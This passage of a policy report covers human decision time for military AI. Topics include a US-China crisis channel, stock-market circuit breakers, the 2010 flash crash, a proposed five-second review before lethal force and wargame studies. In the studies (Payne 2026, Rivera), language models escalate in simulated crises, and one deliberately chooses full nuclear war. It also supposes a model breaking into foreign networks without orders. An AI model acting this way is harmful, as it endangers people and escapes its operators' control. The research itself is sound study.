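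Those demands are stricter than anything in the 1963 memorandum, and surprising from a country that has often treated contact as optional. They are one media outlet's suggestions, not the government's position, although the account said it had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Those people told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific issues in November.

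On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, and that the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

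Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. They and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still said the next AI dialogue was due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place before the month ended, or whether anyone can yet send a message through the channel.

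*Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), says in its title that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". Hourly test messages, like those between Washington and Moscow, would be an easy way to begin. Replies would show that the equipment works and is staffed, and an unanswered test would reveal a problem before a crisis did.

### Asking the other side to pause

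A hotline could also carry a request to pause. Suppose six of A's uncrewed boats lose contact with their operators 30 kilometres from B's warships and keep moving towards them at 10 metres per second. They will arrive in 50 minutes. A's duty officer tells B what has happened and asks it to hold fire for 20 minutes while A tries to regain control. The exchange takes six minutes, and B's orders take another five to reach its ships. If B agrees and the 20 minutes start when the orders arrive, the boats will still be more than 11 kilometres away when the pause ends, and B will have 19 minutes to destroy them.

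B would have to stop its ships, including any automatic defences, from firing at the boats. A would have to stop launching or moving other forces nearby, since B would otherwise suspect that the lost boats were a distraction. Both could keep their radars and analysis software running, because more information makes the pause safer. Each would also keep the right to respond if a boat released a weapon.

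The boats are the only thing A cannot pause, because it has lost contact with them. Their designers would have to plan for this, for instance by making each boat stop after ten minutes without a signal. Speed also limits what a call can do. An uncrewed aircraft flying at 200 metres per second would cover the 30 kilometres in two and a half minutes, before the duty officers had finished talking.

A pause of this kind is a minimum decision time triggered by an incoming message. This solves one of the problems with starting the clock when software recommends a strike, because both sides have a record of when the message was sent and received. The clock should start when B's equipment automatically confirms receipt. If it started only when an officer answered, B could avoid the wait by not answering. The parties would also need to limit how often each may request a pause, or A could use repeated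 requests to delay B's defences while it moved its own forces.

The September 2026 channel is probably the wrong one for the boats. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American preparations, and public descriptions of the channel concern serious incidents involving AI models, not encounters at sea. An official who receives an alert about a model may have no authority over a warship. The planned military memorandum would be a better place for requests to hold fire, provided it authorizes duty officers to relay and answer them quickly.

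The AI channel could suit a slower kind of emergency. If a model developed in A broke into computer networks in B without orders from A's government, B might mistake the intrusion for a state attack. A could identify the model, share what it knew about the intrusion and ask B to delay any retaliation for 24 hours. B could keep blocking the intruder and repairing its systems in the meantime, so waiting would do it fairly little harm. If someone answered the call, even a leader-level exchange that took an hour would fit easily within the 24 hours.

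## Stock-market circuit breakers and speed limits on trading

When A's boats lost contact with their operators, A had to ask B to hold fire, and B could have refused. A stock exchange can impose a pause without asking traders to agree. Many exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move by a set amount, and a few also slightly delay every order. People who worry about a flash war often cite these rules as a model, because software already makes the fastest decisions in trading.

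### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

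High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2.45 few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency firms were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7 percent in roughly the same time.

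Then a safety device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to a letter from the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the price rose from 1,056.75 points when trading resumed to 1,097 within three minutes. The pause interrupted the machines' reactions to one another for long enough for buyers to return. It didn't remove the original cause of the fall, as the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2.51.

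CME has an interest in crediting its own mechanism, and prices might have stopped falling without it. But the fall ended within seconds of the pause, and the regulators also found that selling pressure eased during it.

The E-mini pause lasted five seconds, the same length as one proposed delay before lethal force. That is too short for anyone to study a market, so the pause is good evidence that a halt can break a feedback loop between machines, but not that halts improve human judgment.

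People in the stock market did get time to think that afternoon, but the result was worse. As the E-mini fell, many firms' own trading systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Staff wondered whether their data were wrong or there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about, and many sensibly stopped trading. With so few traders left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

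The five-second pause stopped everyone in the E-mini market at once, whereas each firm that paused on its own left the market running with one fewer buyer.

### Halts for the whole market and for single stocks

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day. The breakers did not stop share trading in May 2010, because the lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall and the Dow fell only about 9 percent. Under tighter rules that the exchanges adopted in 2012, trading in all American shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A 13 percent fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20 percent fall closes the markets for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3.25 p.m.

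The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared, explains how a halt begins. One central processor receives a new index value every second and compares it with the three thresholds. When the index crosses a threshold, the processor sends out a message, and the exchanges halt trading in more than 9,000 securities.

Regulators also introduced limits for single stocks. From June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The system that replaced this rule, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the preceding five minutes. For large companies the band is 5 percent either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge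 of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. All four halts came at the 7 percent threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
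| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Second-to-second price swings settled after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, announced on DerivSource that it had also found that selling pressure eased afterwards. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and it is hard to know what prices would have done without the halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

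### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and dropped it within a week. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7 percent it stopped for the day. On the first trading day, 4 January, the first halt came at about 1.13 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Prices plunged again when trading resumed, and trading soon stopped for the day.

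On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and investors traded for less than 15 minutes because the first halt took up 15 minutes of that time. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that the regulator thought the breaker had amplified the market's swings.

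A likely explanation is that investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before trading stops. Their selling brings the halt closer, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Because China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, the first halt was also a sign that the market might soon close for the day.

The US stock-market circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later the index fell to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Exchanges and regulators decided afterwards that the thresholds had been too low and too close together, and analysts said the same about China's in 2016.

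Chen and three colleagues modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt is risky for shareholders because they can't sell if bad news arrives during it. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, fewer people are willing to hold shares, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. They then examined trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings grew at an increasing rate as the market neared a halt.

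The working group saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, noting that prices fell well past 7 percent after the March 2020 halts and stopped just short of 13 on 16 March. This isn't very convincing, because a magnet effect would appear in how fast prices fell before the threshold, not in where they ended up. But Chen's data are also inconclusive, since a market close to a halt is usually in trouble already. The case against tight thresholds is stronger than the case against circuit breakers in general.

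### Rules that slow every trade

Circuit breakers act only in emergencies, but IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, slows every incoming order by 350 microseconds, or millionths of a second, by sending it through 38 miles of coiled cable. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so if the price of a share changes elsewhere, it can update customers' orders that are tied to the market price before a faster trader takes advantage of the old price. The delay protects slow traders from fast ones but doesn't give anyone time to think, since a blink takes hundreds of times longer.

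The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim wanted to go further. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), they studied the E-mini, which trades in Chicago, and a fund in New York that follows the same index. When the price jumps in Chicago, offers in New York are out of date for a moment, and the first firm to accept them makes an almost riskless profit. As firms became much faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

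A made-up example shows why trading firms spend so much on speed. Ten equally fast firms compete for profits of $100 a day, so each wins $10 on average. Faster equipment costs $8 a day. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins the whole $100. If all ten buy it, each still wins $10 on average but now pays $8 for the equipment, and any firm that went back to the old equipment would win nothing. All ten would be better off if nobody had upgraded, but whatever the others do, each firm earns more by upgrading. States may face a similar problem with military speed.

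The three economists' model also explains who pays. One of *N* firms offers to buy and sell a share at prices that differ by a spread *s*. When news changes the value of the share by more than *s*/2, this firm rushes to cancel its offer while the others rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If all the firms are equally fast, the one making the offer loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, even though it saw the news at the same moment as the rest. It covers these losses by charging ordinary investors a wider spread. New firms join until there is no profit left, at which point

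*N* × *c* = *λ* × *s*/2,

where *c* is each firm's spending on speed and *λ* is the rate at which investors arrive to trade. The left side is the total cost of the race, and the right side is what investors pay through the spread. Investors therefore pay for the whole race, and no firm ends up ahead.

Budish and his colleagues proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that was a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, about one time in a thousand. If several firms noticed the same outdated offer, they would have to outbid one another for it. The auctions would remove most of the reward for being first without requiring firms to slow down.

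Later measurements supported the idea that the race is expensive. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used records of every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out. For each of the largest companies, they found about one race a minute, and the winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Most were worth very little, but together they would cost investors around $5 billion a year worldwide if other stock markets resembled London's.

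Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions, and in March 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Exchanges earn money from selling fast connections, and one that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors.

### Proposals for military circuit breakers

Paul Scharre of CNAS compared markets with war in a 2018 article excerpted by CNAS, and wrote that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still saw no good way to call a timeout in a war. He found a speed limit on warfare appealing but said he didn't know how it would work in practice. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, nevertheless summarised his view as "circuit breakers are vital, but bans are unlikely". His doubts are compatible with that summary if by circuit breakers he means limits that each state builds into its own systems.

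*Preventing a flash war*, written by two US Army veterans and a mathematician and published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, contains the most detailed plan. It suggests an "escalation metric" that would combine measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. If the metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, while sensors kept working so that commanders could see what was happening.

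It makes sense for a military circuit breaker to cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a US-Chinese flash war that ended in a limited nuclear exchange although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. A breaker that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied to that war.

The Penn writers acknowledge that no one controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls trading, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker. They would design the metric to catch subtler aggression and would let defenders respond proportionately. They also accept that preventing a wider war might mean short-term tactical defeats for defenders.

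I find that last concession hard to imagine a government making.

A surprise invasion would raise the metric quickly, and the breaker might stop the defender's counterattack after the attacker had taken the ground it wanted. An attacker could plan for this and use the pause to dig in.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command-and-control systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Such a firebreak resembles the price band on a single stock more than a market-wide halt, because it blocks certain acts and lets everything else continue. Software would have difficulty recognising those acts. For example, a strike on an ordinary air-defence radar could look like the start of a nuclear attack if the radar also gives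 warning of missiles. A fixed list of sites that AI systems may not propose as targets would be cruder but easier to build.

### What exchanges have and rival states lack

An exchange can enforce a halt by no longer matching orders, which leaves a trader who wants to ignore it with nobody to trade through. A missile works without the other side's cooperation, so a military halt would depend on each state stopping its own weapons.

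Traders also accept a halt more easily because it binds their competitors at the same moment. Even American markets don't always stop simultaneously. In March 2020 CME wasn't connected to the data feed that carried the halt messages, so its staff halted trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts changed hands in the gaps. If B's forces stopped a minute after A's, a drone flying at 200 metres per second could cover 12 kilometres in that time.

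Stock exchanges can all base a trading halt on the S&P 500, but war has no such shared measure. Suppose states A and B agree to stop all automatic fire in a disputed zone for 15 minutes once either side has lost five drones there in ten minutes. If A loses five drones, but B shot down only four and the fifth crashed in bad weather, A would think the halt had begun while B would not. B would have to trust A's count, and A could crash a drone on purpose whenever a halt would be useful.

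Rival states would also find it harder to establish the facts afterwards. The SEC and CFTC had legal access to trading records and still took almost five months to publish their findings on the flash crash. Five years after the crash, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to it. Rival states would have to agree on what happened without a common record or a regulator, probably while blaming each other.

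Exchanges can also cancel trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low prices also attract buyers, which is probably why a five-second pause was enough in 2010. A military pause has no similar stabilising force. A government that has just lost a ship may spend the pause preparing to retaliate, so a pause helps mainly when both sides want to stop and need time to tell each other.

### What two states could copy

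The easiest practice to copy is the conference call. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the New York Stock Exchange opened a line to other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 percent, and kept it open until trading resumed. Two armed forces could do the same when uncrewed systems begin to gather in one area, before any shots are fired. They could also rehearse their procedures. The American market's data processors test the halt system four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. A 2022 SEC notice describes a proposal to also require the exchanges to write a report analysing any halt, much as the American and Soviet navies reviewed incidents each year.

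States could also borrow some of the design. Copying the US limit of one halt per threshold per day would make it harder to use repeated pauses as a tactic. South Korea's breaker guards against brief errors. On 28 July 2026, it halted trading only after the main index had been down more than 8 percent for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A military trigger could likewise require a signal to persist.

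Earlier that morning, the Korean exchange had used a milder measure called a sidecar, which temporarily restricts computer-programmed trading. A military version would stop automatic fire but still let officers order shots. A state would give up much less by agreeing to this than to a complete ceasefire, and the rule would directly target the loop of machines reacting to each other. Its weakness is that an opponent usually can't tell whether a person or a program fired.

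The magnet effect is a reason to set any military threshold well above the level of routine incidents. A commander who expects all automatic fire to stop in ten minutes has a reason to use it before then. That incentive would be stronger than a trader's, because losing a fleet is much worse than being unable to sell shares for an afternoon. The right level would also change over time. American exchanges changed their thresholds or the length of their halts in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2012, partly because technology had made trading faster. Two states would need a simple way to revise the agreed numbers, since renegotiating a treaty each time would be too slow.

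A state could also limit its own systems without an agreement, for example by requiring an officer to renew permission after every ten automatic shots. This would reduce the risk that a software error starts a battle. But the trading firms that paused on their own in 2010 left fewer buyers and sellers in the market, and a warship whose defences paused during a missile attack would be unprotected. Such limits are therefore better suited to offensive weapons than to missile defences.

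Batch auctions would be the hardest to copy, because they need an operator that can make everyone's orders take effect at the same time. States can only approximate them by reducing the advantage of moving first, for example by spreading aircraft across more airfields or keeping missiles on submarines.

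## The proposal for a five-second delay before lethal force

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for human review before an AI-controlled weapon kills. Such a law would not need a treaty, but it would bind only US forces. Unlike most proposals for a minimum decision time, this one specifies a number, so readers can examine the evidence behind it.

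### What the law would require

The delay would apply to lethal decisions that are not time-critical, whether the target is a person, vehicle, ship or aircraft. It would exempt systems that stop incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets and anti-tank missiles. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for covert action. The armed services could set longer delays, for instance where many civilians live nearby.

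Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives two descriptions of when the delay would apply. Its policy paper puts the five seconds before an "autonomous lethal engagement", which might leave out systems like Maven, where an officer approves each strike. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a shorter article by ARI analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, counts the five seconds from the machine's recommendation to the attack, which would include such systems.

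A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects would meet the delay requirement. ARI says the law would make human approval the norm. For that to happen, the text would have to require approval as well as a delay.

Current Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time for it. ARI prefers a statute because commanders would then have to justify taking people out of a decision. In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI president Carson, with Steinhauser and Beall, asked the armed services committees to write human control of lethal decisions into the annual defence bill.

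A House bill introduced on 17 July 2026 would instead require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Oversight without approval would apparently be enough, because of the word "or". For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill exempts missile defence.

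Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Senate's version of the defence bill in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* and complained that the House version did not strengthen oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or attacks. Judging by these accounts, lawmakers have taken up human oversight but not the five-second delay.

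### Where the number comes from

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven, and that waiting ten starts to have drawbacks. A five-second delay falls between these limits.

The first two figures are based mainly on research about drivers taking over from automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was slower or faster than their own.

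The table shows how much their errors fell with longer viewing. Each figure is the average improvement divided by how much that improvement varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants reproduced | From 1 to 3 seconds | From 3 to 7 seconds | From 7 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Positions of the cars | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
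| Overall layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 1.47 |

Only people's perception of the overall layout follows the pattern ARI describes. Between three and seven seconds, they hardly got better at counting or placing the cars. Their judgments of speed improved most after seven seconds and were still improving at 20. An officer deciding whether a boat is attacking needs to know how it is moving as well as where it is, so five seconds looks too short for that decision. Lu and colleagues also note that their task mainly tested perception, not whether people understood which cars mattered.

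*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review about people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely, interprets the same experiment as showing that people need longer to perceive the layout, between 7 and 20 seconds.

Other driving research is more favorable to ARI's proposal. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did much better. In a simulator experiment with 50 drivers, those who had four seconds to take over looked at 29 percent of hidden hazards on average, and those who had six looked at 47 percent. One or two seconds can evidently matter a good deal in this range. But *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness* (Wright, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which young, distracted drivers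 needed at least eight seconds to become as aware as drivers who had been in control throughout.

The ten-second figure comes from research on telling friendly forces from enemies. As ARI describes it, people identified forces less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. The problem was old information rather than waiting, since an officer who waits ten seconds in front of a live display has newer information at the end.

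The drivers in the Dutch experiment were also ready, because they looked at a cross on the screen for five seconds before each video. Weapon crews are often not ready when an alert comes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, quotes a US general's description of air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely requires them to act. A crew might spend part of the five-second delay working out what the alert was about.

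Five seconds is arguably enough time to notice an obvious mistake, but ARI itself puts it at the low end of the time human judgment needs.

### What reviewers do with the time

Even an alert officer may simply agree with the software. Psychologists call this uncritical trust automation bias, and ARI cites research that it gets worse as time gets shorter. But ARI reports no effect sizes, and no experiment in which people checked targets with and without an extra five seconds. The proposal needs this measurement more than any other. Suppose software makes *N* recommendations, a fraction *p* of them are wrong, and a reviewer with *t* seconds catches a fraction *c*(*t*) of the errors. Review then prevents

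*N* × *p* × *c*(*t*)

mistaken attacks. To use invented numbers, if 60 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, they prevent six mistaken attacks and approve 54. A five-second minimum is useful only if *c*(5) is clearly higher than the share that reviewers catch when they rush. The five-second pause in futures trading is no evidence of that, since it worked by interrupting machines.

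Reviews of targets in Gaza reportedly lasted about 20 seconds, four times ARI's minimum. In *Preventing Blind Trust*, Jeong and Yeo link these reviews to Lavender, a system that reportedly used AI to list suspected Hamas members, and say that was barely enough time to take in superficial details. The Israeli military disputed such accounts in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

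A time rule could not settle this dispute, because a 20-second review would satisfy ARI's law whether the officer had weighed the evidence or only glanced at a name. An officer who already knew the case might decide well in that time.

The law would hardly have slowed the campaign in Iran either. At five seconds each, one officer could have approved the first day's 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half. Delays can run at the same time, so an officer who received ten recommendations together could spend half a second on each and still comply.

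ARI accepts that time alone is not enough. It also wants training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and certification of AI systems before the Pentagon buys them. Each certified system would come with a document listing its known failures and when not to use it. Hawley would probably put training first, because he concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

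The House bill gives the reviewer a definite task by requiring a check against a second source. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) objects that the problem "cannot be reduced to who clicks last", which seems a little unfair, since the bill also requires this check. But the check depends on the second source being accurate. If officers had compared the school in Minab with the same outdated map, they might have met the requirement and still bombed it.

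### Deadlines and reflection in AI models

Officers may also take advice from language models, so it matters how the models behave when time is running out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a stated deadline.

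GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight deadline games. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six deadline games. On Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale, GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) in deadline games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. Two of its games reached full nuclear war, but both times a random accident built into the simulation had made its chosen move more extreme. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

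These deadlines marked the end of the game and did not limit how long the models could think. The models followed the same reflection and forecasting steps before every move in both kinds of game. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. With so few games, the percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

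The study therefore can't show whether a five-second pause would make a model more cautious, but it suggests a risk in longer waiting periods. If a state knows when its opponent's wait will end and expects to be worse off afterwards, it may escalate before then, much as traders sell ahead of a trading halt.

Instructions may affect a model more than the time it has to decide. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models all tended to escalate in a simulated 14-day crisis. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and told it to write down its private thoughts before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 28 percent when it was told to balance its objectives against unwanted reactions, and by 57 percent when it was told to consider ways of de-escalating.

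Ten runs per instruction with one weak model is thin evidence, and users can leave the instruction out. Still, the result is consistent with the human case, where a specific task during the wait probably helps more than the wait itself.

### Why missile defence needs an exception

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away reaches a tank in about half a second, so Trophy would be useless if it had to wait five seconds. Ballistic missiles take longer to arrive, but Hawley thinks intercepting them is still too fast and complex for a person to control each step, and a large attack could overwhelm a crew that tried. After two Patriot accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though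 luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

The accidents also show the danger of letting such systems fire quickly. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that one contributing factor was a failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Real targets were also rare. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered, and 41,000 aircraft sorties.

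ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence, is the better source, and it found that the crew had "about one minute to decide". It also found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. These findings contradict ARI's figure but strengthen the case for waiting, because the extra time would have brought new evidence, as it did in the nuclear false alarms. It is unclear whether five seconds would have been enough.

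As a safeguard, commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that taking the launchers off standby amounted to an order to fire.

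Patriot is ARI's main example of a rushed decision, but the proposed delay would probably not have applied to either accident. Both times the system reported an incoming missile, and ARI exempts defences against incoming munitions. If the exemption depends on how the computer classifies a target, the delay won't apply when the computer misclassifies an aircraft as a missile.

### How exceptions could empty the rule

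ARI's shorter article opens with an officer on a destroyer who must approve an attack on a small armed boat closing on an aircraft carrier's escort group. The five-second rule should apply because the boat is a platform, but a commander could reasonably call the attack time-critical defence and claim the exemption.

A numerical test would be harder to interpret loosely. Congress could waive the delay only when the decision window is shorter than five seconds. A boat moving at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time, so the delay would still apply if the boat were several kilometres outside its weapons' range. Trophy would remain exempt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so it would have had to wait. The estimate of the time left would often come from the same system that had classified the target, so the test would reduce the problem but not remove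 it.

The waiver is a bigger weakness because ARI's proposal sets no limit on how long a waiver may last or how many weapons it may cover. Commanders would have to notify Congress, but one notice could suspend the delay for a whole theatre until the war ended. Congress could limit each waiver to a named system and make it expire after a day or two, although outsiders would still struggle to check what happened while it was in force.

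Commanders would have good reasons to ask for waivers. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. It replies that American systems already work with delays, such as when data arrive late. But the new delay would add to the existing ones, so this only partly answers the concern. A domestic rule would probably be easier to maintain in a campaign like the one in Iran, where the United States largely set the pace, than against an equally fast opponent.

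### Longer delays at escalation thresholds

Another approach is to slow only the decisions that could widen a war. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay in Oxford Political Review by the Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed, suggests mandatory human review when a conflict is about to cross an important threshold, delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. The essay doesn't specify the thresholds or the length of the delays.

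Suppose software recommends that State A strike State B's mainland for the first time. Under a rule of this kind, A would wait six hours while a separate team looked for evidence against the strike. Once A had struck the mainland, later strikes there would need only the normal review. Commanders would face such a delay a few times in a war, whereas a five-second rule would affect thousands of decisions. Six hours is also enough time to get new satellite images, consult allies or call B, none of which an officer can do in five seconds.

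Choosing the thresholds is the hard part. A could hit targets ever closer to B's border without triggering the delay. The first strike on the mainland might also be urgent, for instance if B was about to launch missiles from there, and A would then want an exception much like the one for missile defence. The challenge team would need enough independence to disagree with a commander who wanted to proceed. Even so, a team with six hours has a realistic chance of finding a mistake such as an outdated map, while an officer with five seconds could catch it only if it was already visible on the screen.

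## Pledges to keep humans in control of military AI

Government pledges have been less specific than these proposals. Since 2022 several governments have promised that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 the United States announced a broader understanding with China on military AI. None of these pledges sets a minimum time for a human to decide.

### What the nuclear states have promised

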